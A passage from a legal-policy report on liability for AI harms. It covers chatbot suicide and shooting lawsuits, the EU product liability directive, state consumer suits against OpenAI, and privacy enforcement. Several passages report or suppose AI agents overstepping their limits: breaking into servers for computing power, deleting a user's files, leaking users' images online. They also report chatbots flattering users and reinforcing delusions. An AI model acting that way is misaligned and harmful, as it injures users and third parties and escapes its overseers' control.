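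The order against Google could matter more to frontier developers. Conway accepted that Google might be liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the underlying technology and helped integrate it into the app. Goldman fears that any company that licenses its model to other firms could now be strictly liable for whatever they build with it. The order is probably narrower, since it relied on Google's close involvement, so a developer that only sells access to a model would have a better defense.

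### The speech defense

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. It relied partly on its users' right to receive speech. Courthouse News reports that the company also cited failed lawsuits over suicides that families had blamed on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. The American Enterprise Institute's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors* finds a "mountain" of precedent for the company's position.

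Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. Goldman thinks that words strung together are obviously speech, and that the only real question is who is speaking.

The critics are probably right that a chatbot's sentences are speech in some sense. People can be liable for speech such as fraud and defamation, so this wouldn't necessarily end a lawsuit, but it would make many cases much harder to win. If a court treated a chatbot's replies like song lyrics, a claimant might have to show that they amounted to incitement, which requires an intention to cause harm that no developer is likely to have. The speech defense is far less useful when an AI agent deletes files or breaks into a server,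 because the victim is suing over what the agent did rather than what it said.

The companies asked for an immediate appeal, and Conway refused in July 2025. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the order. Other judges can find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

### The San Francisco cases

The largest group of private cases against OpenAI is in San Francisco. In February 2026, a California court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brought twelve suits from different parts of the state together so that one judge could handle the questions they share. By December 1 there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

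The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, encouraged suicidal thinking and worsened users' mental health. They blame a design that flattered users and say OpenAI rushed it to market without enough testing. In one of the newest cases, the father of a 15-year-old in Lebanon alleges that the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when his son disclosed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so a family abroad can sue it there without the jurisdictional problems California would have with a foreign developer.

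OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its court filings as a "software-based service". At the start of December, the central legal question in the cases was still whether it was a product or a service. Earlier decisions differ. According to National Law Review, a California state judge held in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state considered separately whether each feature worked like a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually seen software as a service.

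Even if a court agrees that ChatGPT is a service, OpenAI could still owe damages, because a negligence claim doesn't require a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts. The families suing OpenAI would mainly lose the *Barker* rule, which makes the company justify its design. They would instead have to use OpenAI's own records to prove that it was careless.

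### When a user hurts somebody else

Weil's argument for liability is mostly about harm to strangers. The clearest American test of strangers' rights is a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Her *Complaint*, in the federal court in Tallahassee, names OpenAI and the accused gunman as defendants. A survivor sued OpenAI separately in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

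OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

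OpenAI's argument has a solid basis in American law. People generally have no duty to control what someone else does, or to warn possible victims, unless they have a special relationship with that person or with a victim. The famous exception is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case holding that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. A Florida appeals court declined to follow it in 1991. A chatbot company can also argue that its relationship with its users is weaker than a therapist's relationship with a patient.

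Joshi's better argument is that OpenAI helped to create the danger. Florida law imposes a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others, and Conway used that principle in *Garcia*. The dispute is then about what OpenAI had to foresee. It very likely didn't foresee this attack, but it certainly knew that some people would try to use ChatGPT to plan violence. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developers' public warnings about misuse will make it easier to call misuse foreseeable, and expect states to disagree about this, as states do about guns.

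A developer's liability could depend on what it knew about a user. In another case, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her stalker's delusions. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, her complaint alleges that she reported the abuse and OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't restrict his account. Courts could consistently rule for OpenAI in Florida and for Doe in California, because only Doe says she told the company about a particular dangerous user. But if liability depended entirely on such reports, developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous users themselves.

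Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions, and both estates sued OpenAI. On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that the mother's case in state court was not a reason to dismiss the son's federal case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling lets the two lawsuits run side by side but doesn't decide whether OpenAI owes either estate anything.

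### Europe's new product liability rules

EU legislation has answered the question that the San Francisco court has yet to decide. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules for products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The new rules treat software, including AI systems, as a product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that develops an AI agent, or sells one under its own brand, counts as the manufacturer. It is liable for harm from a defect even if it took every care, and it can't avoid this liability through its terms of service.

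A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, a product's ability to keep learning after release and the effect of security weaknesses. A maker remains responsible for defects it introduces through later updates.

The directive makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a defect is established and the harm is typical of it, the court must also presume causation. If a case is so technical that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving a defect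 or a causal link even after disclosure, she needs to show only that it is likely. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

The last rule could help the 100 users in the earlier example slightly. It was written for claimants who can't explain how a complex product failed. If everyone agrees that the missing safeguard would have worked only 40% of the time, it is hard to call the causal link likely.

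Developers will probably rely on the "development risk" defense. A maker isn't liable if scientific and technical knowledge, when it released the product or last controlled it, was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Developers have a better claim to this defense than most manufacturers because nobody can fully predict what a frontier model will do. But the defense fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, even if the developer didn't, and developers have published many warnings about how their models misbehave. The directive lets member states exclude the defense in some circumstances, so its availability may vary across the EU.

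The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies without commercial activity. That could exempt a university that releases an open-weight model, but a company that builds the model into a product it sells would be liable for that product.

Member states also have until December 9 to pass laws implementing the directive. Until a state does, a victim there can't use the directive directly against a private company. Judges would have to read the state's older law as generously as its wording allows, and the victim might have a claim against the government for missing the deadline. A model released before the deadline may stay under the old rules until its developer substantially modifies it.

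### Three losses from one faulty agent

Suppose that France has passed the necessary law and that in 2027 a woman in Lyon buys an AI agent to manage her computer and heating. A defect makes the agent go beyond its limits. The agent overheats her water, which scalds her, and deletes her family photographs. It then breaks into a hosting company's servers to get more computing power.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? | Reason |
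|---|---|---|
| €20,000 in treatment and lost pay | Yes | It covers physical injury, and psychological harm that doctors recognize |
| €1,500 to recover her photographs | Yes, if she didn't use them for work | It covers destroyed or corrupted data, but not data with a professional use |
| €400,000 for the hosting company to investigate and rebuild | No | Only individuals can claim, and it excludes property used only for business |

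The second answer would change if the facts were slightly different. If she could restore the photographs from a free backup, she would have no loss that the directive covers. If she had also used them to advertise a business, the directive would not cover their loss. If the agent had published them instead of deleting them, she would have to rely on privacy law, because the directive doesn't treat a leak as damage.

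The hosting company, which has the largest bill, would have to sue under ordinary French law and prove that the developer was at fault. Hugging Face would have been in a similar position if it had sued over last summer's attack in a European court. Even an individual might have had no claim under the directive in that case, because OpenAI was still testing the main model in the attack. A manufacturer isn't liable under the directive for a product it never put on the market or into service.

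### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that might have helped the hosting company. It would have kept each country's fault rules but made them easier to use. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. Businesses as well as individuals could have relied on the directive, but they would still have had to prove the fault itself. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

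The break-ins of 2026 reopened the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over it in the European Parliament on October 22. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared a harmful model to an exploding phone charger and asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the center-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

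Kokalari's answer leaves out compensation. The AI Act lets officials fine a developer, but none of the fine goes to the company whose servers the developer's agents damaged. The gap van Sparrentak wants to close also exists, because the new product rules mostly apply once a product reaches the market, and the recent break-ins happened before that.

The split doesn't follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss belongs to the same political group as Kokalari, but Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, names him among the members who see gaps in the law (Jahangir 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. But only the Commission can formally propose an EU law, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has repeatedly said the AI Act is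 enough.

### Rulings that would settle the argument

Dickinson expects courts to adapt general law to AI, while Weil expects them to leave too much harm uncompensated unless legislatures act. An appeals court decision on facts like those in Florida would be strong evidence of who is right. If developers owe strangers nothing unless they knew of a particular plan, general law will rarely compensate the victims of misuse. Weil's Rhode Island bill wouldn't help them either, because it excludes harm that the user intended. Their best hope would then be a broader liability statute, or safety rules that prevent the misuse.

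A ruling on the speech defense could limit developers' liability more than any other ruling. If a California appeals court decides that ChatGPT is a service, the legislature can pass a law that calls it a product, but no state can overrule a Supreme Court decision that the First Amendment bars damages for what a chatbot says. Such a decision would defeat both negligence and strict liability claims over chatbot conversations, though claims over what AI agents do would probably survive.

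Weil also predicts that juries will ask only whether a developer used the industry's usual precautions. A verdict in one of the San Francisco cases could test this. If a jury finds OpenAI negligent for a design that its competitors shared, and the verdict survives an appeal, negligence law is more demanding than he thinks. In Europe, the equivalent test is how the EU's Court of Justice interprets the development risk defense. A broad reading would excuse developers for harm from behavior that nobody knew how to find in advance, which is much of what makes frontier models dangerous.

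Settlements could delay all these answers, since a grieving family has good reason to accept one. The court in the Florida shooting case has not yet decided whether OpenAI owed the victims any duty, and the company has released several generations of models since the shooting.

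## Can consumer protection law enforce safety promises?

A regulator may be able to use consumer protection law to enforce a safety promise that a developer made voluntarily. A developer that publishes a safety commitment and then breaks it may have misled its customers, even if nobody got hurt. The regulator often has to prove only that the company misled them, while an injured person has to prove that a model caused her harm.

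The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used this method on privacy policies since the late 1990s. Facebook told users that they could keep their information private, though no general federal privacy law required it to say so, and the FTC charged it with deception. In 2012 the company settled by accepting a binding order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

### Deception and unfairness

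Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that:

1. the company said, left out or did something likely to mislead customers;
2. a customer acting reasonably in the circumstances would take it in the misleading way; and
3. the point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect the customer's decisions about the product.

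The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

A practice can be unfair even if the company told no lies. To count as unfair, it must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury.

Suppose a developer announces that it tests whether each model can help with biological weapons before release, and then releases one without the test. To prove deception, the FTC needs the announcement, the company's records and a reason to think customers cared about the testing. To prove unfairness, it has to show that the release was likely to injure people and that the model's benefits didn't outweigh the danger. Deception is usually easier to prove because the FTC doesn't have to establish how dangerous the model is.

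Every state has a similar statute. Florida's definition of deception, as set out in its *Complaint* against OpenAI, is close to the federal one. Its definition of unfairness includes practices that are "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers", which gives a judge more discretion.

### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the suit makes ten claims, including deception, negligence and public nuisance. Most concern harm to ChatGPT's users, but the complaint also challenges OpenAI's safety promises. It alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of testing for its GPT-4o model into one week to launch before Google, and that it promised 20% of its computing power to research on controlling advanced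 AI but delivered 1% to 2%. It also lists as deceptive the statement that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing.

Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in their complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe without good grounds. They say its nonprofit status, its app's age rating and the pledge of computing power were part of a façade of safety. They also cite the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

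All the attorneys general in the October group except Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies that apply to the whole industry.

The potential penalties depend on how courts count violations. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court counted each of a million misled Floridians as a separate violation, the maximum would be $10 billion. Iowa's maximum is $40,000 per violation, but under its statute, repeating the same conduct to more people doesn't by itself create more violations. The states sued after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT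 hurt kids and lied to adults*). Even a small fraction of that would far exceed SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation.

On September 28, Florida also asked the court for a temporary pretrial order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The order would also keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from misrepresenting its safety. The state argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

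A county judge who granted the whole request would be using a general consumer statute to regulate the development of frontier models, and would go further than SB 53 does. The judge is more likely to grant the part about advertising, because an order usually has to match the violation.

### What the FTC has pursued, and what it has dropped

The FTC's AI cases have mostly been about exaggerated sales claims. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* describes five cases that the agency announced in September 2024, three of which involved deceptive business opportunities. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a tool that could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The agency said the tool was 53% accurate on general text. Anyone can check a claim like that by running the tool, but a claim about how a developer manages catastrophic risk is much harder to check.

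The agency has also reversed one of its 2024 cases. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews, and the FTC accused it of giving people the means to post fake ones. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson voted against the case. By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and he and the only other sitting commissioner set aside the order against Rytr. They found that the alleged facts didn't violate section 5 and that the order burdened AI innovation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

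Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) reads the FTC's Rytr decision as an attempt to rule out cases that rest mainly on speculation about how customers will misuse a product. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* expects the agency to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair. That requirement would exclude much of what safety statutes are meant to prevent, because a model that could help someone build a weapon may not have hurt anyone yet.

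The FTC can still bring deception cases. Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* quotes the agency's statement that it will continue to pursue companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI".

The break-ins of 2026 renewed the FTC's interest. On September 30 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October. The investigation may end without a case.

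The FTC's confirmation came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory AI accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). If the companies use that accord to reassure customers and then ignore it, the FTC could treat the breach as deception.

### SB 53's own ban on false statements

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their safety frameworks.

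| | FTC Act, section 5 | Florida's consumer statute | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the statement must be likely to mislead | Consumers | Consumers | Anyone |
| Is good faith a defense? | No | No, though penalties require willfulness | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |
| Who can sue | The FTC | State officials and injured consumers | California's attorney general |
| Penalty | Usually none for a first violation; over $50,000 for each violation of an order | Up to $10,000 per willful violation | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
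| Can a court order the company to change its conduct? | Yes | Yes | The act provides only for penalties |

SB 53 covers some statements that consumer law would not. If a developer lied to legislators about an experimental model, no customer would have relied on the lie, but the developer could still have broken SB 53.

Older California law may also fill gaps in SB 53. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, prosecutors can treat a breach of almost any other statute as unfair competition and seek a court order and up to $2,500 per violation. The state could then act against smaller frontier developers, whom SB 53's penalty doesn't cover, and make large developers follow their frameworks. A developer would argue that legislators meant SB 53's penalty to be the only remedy. The state has the better argument, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, but a court would have to decide.

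### Promises that are hard to break

Courts distinguish factual claims from puffery, which is vague praise that no reasonable customer would rely on. Puffery isn't deceptive, and OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" comes close to it. Florida therefore needs more specific promises, but its two best examples both have problems.

The first is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge of 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 a year later, using 20 units would keep the promise, even though that would be only 2% of the new total. Florida would have to show which total OpenAI's percentages referred to. It would also have to show that the pledge mattered to people deciding whether to use ChatGPT, and probably few subscribers had heard of it.

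The second is the testing of GPT-4o. Florida's complaint says that OpenAI's own safety framework required extensive evaluation, including by outside auditors, for high-risk systems. But OpenAI rated GPT-4o as medium risk, so that requirement may not have applied. Florida can still argue that a rushed week of tests made OpenAI's general assurances misleading. A judge would then have to decide how much testing an ordinary customer expects.

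A developer can also change its promises. In a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons, the FTC objected when the company loosened its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it had already collected. Safety promises are different because a subscriber who dislikes a new framework can usually cancel. A developer that openly publishes a weaker framework has probably not deceived anyone, but it may have if it leaves the old version on its website. Some frameworks also state when the developer may relax them. Since April 2025, OpenAI's has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

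### Models without customers, and victims who bought nothing

Consumer protection law is poorly suited to governing a developer's tests of a model that nobody can buy. In August 2026, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that the Hugging Face breach might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws. They demanded that OpenAI stop its advanced hacking tests until it could show it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama then issued a subpoena under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Neither the letter nor Alabama's announcement identifies a statement that misled a customer.

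Investigators might find that a safety promise misled customers even when the people in danger were not customers. In 2002 the California Supreme Court let a false advertising case proceed over Nike's public statements about how workers were treated in the factories that made its shoes. Nike had addressed those statements partly to customers. The parties later settled. By the same reasoning, a developer that tells customers it keeps experimental models securely contained could be liable if its containment is much weaker than it claims.

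The states could also argue that the tests were unfair. The FTC has used its unfairness power against data brokers that sold the locations of people who had never dealt with them, so the injured consumer doesn't have to be a customer. Hugging Face couldn't have avoided the attack. But the states would have to show that careless testing is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, and an attack on one company's servers is limited evidence of that. Iowa's claim over agent testing may let a court decide the question.

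Enforcement also depends on who holds office. Ferguson's votes on Rytr show how quickly the FTC can reverse its position. State law gives some protection against this because any state can bring a case if the FTC no longer wants to. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* explains how other states can adapt Kentucky's claims under their own consumer statutes.

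### Subpoenas and court orders

The attorneys general can demand the evidence, which is a good reply to some of these objections. The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* describes a subpoena that a coalition of states served on OpenAI on June 12, before the Hugging Face breach. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI for its safety protocols and records of how its models behaved, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). A published framework makes such demands more effective because investigators can learn from it which tests to ask about.

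The FTC also planned to seek information from METR, one of the two research groups that studied the breach with OpenAI's permission (Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026)). METR had agreed not to examine how far OpenAI's security had failed, but the FTC is free to ask OpenAI about that directly.

A court order may not make a developer keep its safety promises. In a deception case, the court usually orders the company to stop making the false claim, and a developer can comply by deleting the promise. SB 53 limits this option by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but they can still replace a specific promise with a vaguer one.

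After data breaches, FTC orders have often required companies to run a security program and pay for outside assessments every two years for 20 years. A similar order against a frontier developer would require the independent audits that California's legislators removed from SB 53. But it would bind only that company, and the FTC would first have to win the case or persuade the company to settle.

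### The European version

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims that are likely to change an average consumer's decision. Under the directive, a company also misleads consumers if it tells them it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a firm commitment in that code that is "capable of being verified", as long as this is likely to affect what they buy. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, so this rule might cover a specific promise in that code if OpenAI advertised its signature.

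National authorities and courts, not the AI Office, enforce the directive. In June 2025, for example, Italy's competition authority opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. In Germany, consumer groups and competitors bring many of the cases. When authorities in several countries act together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries. The directive protects only consumers, so it doesn't help a business that bought access to a model because of the developer's safety promises.

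### The ruling that would make a framework binding

Florida could win on its claims about children without showing that OpenAI has to follow its safety framework. A clearer case would be one in which a developer promised to run a particular test, released the model without running it, and nobody got hurt. The court would have to decide whether the promise was a factual claim, whether it mattered to customers, and whether breaking it justified a penalty or an order to run the test. If the court answered yes to all three, the framework would bind the developer under ordinary consumer law, including in states that have no AI safety statute.

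A developer would have the best chance of winning on the question about customers. People choose a chatbot mostly for its price and abilities, and few ask whether the developer tested it for help with biological weapons. Business customers are more likely to ask, especially banks and hospitals that review their suppliers' security before signing a contract. An attorney general who wants to enforce a safety framework would be wise to start with a promise that a developer made to business customers.

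## Can privacy law restrain a frontier model?

On March 30, 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took the chatbot offline there. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025. Privacy regulators have often acted on AI first because they don't have to wait for an AI law. They already have investigators and the power to fine a company or order it to stop using people's data. They also don't have to show that a model is dangerous or has hurt anyone.

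### How a privacy case works in Europe

The Italian authority, the Garante, gets its powers from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR applies when a company uses personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person, such as a photo of someone's face or a user's question about her own illness. Developers collect such data when they train on web pages and when people use their chatbots. It is less clear whether a finished model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of the national authorities, took the view in December 2024 that a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's data from it is insignificant.

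The GDPR requires a company to have one of six legal bases for using personal data, such as consent. Developers can't ask everyone who has ever posted online for consent, so they usually rely on another basis, "legitimate interests". The developer must then have a genuine purpose and need the data for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest.

An authority that suspects a breach can demand records and order the company to change, limit or stop what it is doing. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, 4% is $2 billion, or 2,000 times SB 53's cap for a single violation. The company can challenge the authority's decision in a national court.

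### The ChatGPT fine

The Garante banned ChatGPT in 2023 after a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It suspended the ban on April 11, on conditions that included a media campaign to tell Italians how ChatGPT used their data. ChatGPT returned on April 28.

On November 2, 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It alleged that OpenAI had:

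- failed to report the bug to the Garante
- not shown that it had identified a legal basis before training its models
- explained its use of personal data badly
- had no system for checking users' ages
- failed to run the campaign ordered in 2023

OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and put it at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period.

The Rome court that heard OpenAI's challenge annulled the decision on March 18, 2026, without considering whether any of the breaches had happened (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles data across several EU countries answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main European office. OpenAI had no European office when ChatGPT launched, so Italy was entitled to open a case. But on February 15, 2024, about three weeks after the Garante brought formal charges, the Irish authority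 recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base.

The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then. The judge disagreed and held that any unfinished case has to move to the new lead authority. Otherwise, a court would have to study the breaches in detail just to find out who could rule on them.

OpenAI had incorporated the Irish subsidiary four days after the bug. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that the court made no finding about the company's reasons for doing so. The law firm ADVANT Nctm argues in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) that this procedural defeat is in practice a defeat on the merits. That is true unless Ireland takes up the case, and Ireland's record is not encouraging. PPC Land cites the privacy group noyb's figure that the Irish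 authority had collected only 0.6% of its fines against big companies, though billions of euros of the rest were under appeal.

The ruling matters less in an emergency, because the GDPR lets any affected national authority take urgent measures for up to three months. Italy could probably still impose a ban like the one in 2023, but it would have to leave the final decision and any fine to Ireland.

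In response to the 2023 orders, OpenAI explained its training more fully, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data, and began asking new Italian users their age. It didn't have to retrain the model or limit its capabilities, and people outside Italy kept using ChatGPT throughout the ban.

### DeepSeek and companies with no European office

The Garante had less success with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On January 28, 2025, it asked the two companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They answered that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. That was a weak legal argument, since the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services, even free ones, to people in the EU. On January 30, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. The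 order didn't include a fine.

DeepSeek's app had by then disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but Italians could reportedly still reach the chatbot through its website. DeepSeek had released its R1 model with open weights ten days before the order, so an Italian company could run R1 on its own servers without sending DeepSeek any data. The order didn't cover those copies, although a company that ran one would have its own duties under the GDPR.

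A company with no European office can't use the one-stop shop, so it may face a separate case in every EU country. The court's reason for annulling the ChatGPT fine would not have helped DeepSeek. But an authority may be unable to collect a fine from such a company. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million in 2022. Clearview had no European office and denied that the GDPR applied to it. In 2023, France fined it another €5.2 million for not complying.

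Regulators can sometimes put pressure on companies that do have European offices. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because it sent users' data to China without adequate protection. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove it. Hadfield's proposal to penalize the business customers of unregistered models relies on the same kind of pressure. A foreign developer may also cooperate because it wants access to the European market. DeepSeek promised Italy's competition authority clearer warnings about invented facts, and the authority closed its case in January 2026.

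### American orders to delete a model

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a developer there doesn't need a legal basis to train on personal data, and no national privacy regulator can order it to stop. Federal statutes protect particular kinds of data, such as hospital records and information that websites collect from children. Around twenty states have broader privacy laws, but these generally exclude publicly available information, which makes up much of what developers take from the web. An American regulator would have struggled to bring a complaint like the Garante's about ChatGPT's training.

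The FTC has filled part of this gap with its powers over unfair and deceptive practices. Its most drastic remedy is an order to delete a model as well as the data behind it. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users it would delete their photos if they closed their accounts. It kept the photos, and it used some users' pictures to develop facial recognition. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the photos and the models it built with them. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete algorithms built on data its app collected from children without their parents' permission.

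A deletion order takes away what the company gained from breaking the law, which a small fine may not do. But the FTC has used these orders on narrow models, and mostly in settlements, so courts have hardly tested them. Suppose a developer wrongly used a million private messages of 200 words each, making up 0.002% of a training set of 10 trillion words. Developers have no reliable way to remove the influence of a few documents from a finished model, so an order to delete everything built with the messages would destroy the whole model. A judge might well find that excessive and instead order the developer to leave the messages out of its next model.

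The European Data Protection Board accepted in a 2024 opinion that an authority may order the deletion of a model if milder measures won't work. But neither the FTC nor a European authority could recall copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

### Personal data and danger

If a model gives a user working instructions for making a nerve agent, a privacy authority would have no reason to object, because the instructions aren't about any identifiable person. The authority might order a halt over a separate privacy breach in the same product, but the developer could end the halt by fixing the breach, as OpenAI did within a month in April 2023. A developer could also obey a deletion order, retrain on lawfully obtained data, and end up with a model just as good at chemistry.

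Privacy law can apply to some incidents that safety statutes miss. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports 53 instances in which agents posted images that users had put into ChatGPT. The links weren't publicly listed, and the images came from users who hadn't opted out of training. OpenAI had most of the images removed, but some were still online when it made the disclosure.

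OpenAI almost certainly didn't have to report the leak under SB 53, because no injuries were reported. Under the GDPR, however, a company must report a breach of personal data to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. Accidental disclosure counts as a breach, so it wouldn't matter that nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to post anything.

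The duty would depend on what the images showed and whose they were. A European user's photo of her child would be personal data, but an AI-generated picture of a dragon probably wouldn't be. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked* reports that OpenAI declined to say whether the leaked images were AI-generated or identified real people.

American law might not require a report even for the photo of the child. Every state has a data breach law, but these laws usually cover only listed kinds of information. California's list includes medical information and government ID numbers when they are linked to a name, but it excludes ordinary photographs unless someone uses or stores them for facial recognition. A leaked picture of a passport could still be covered, because it shows a name with a government ID number.

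### When privacy law gets in the way of safety

Privacy law can also make safety rules harder to follow. To notice a user who asks each week about a different step of making a weapon, a developer has to keep records of conversations and connect them. But the GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and delete it when they no longer need it.

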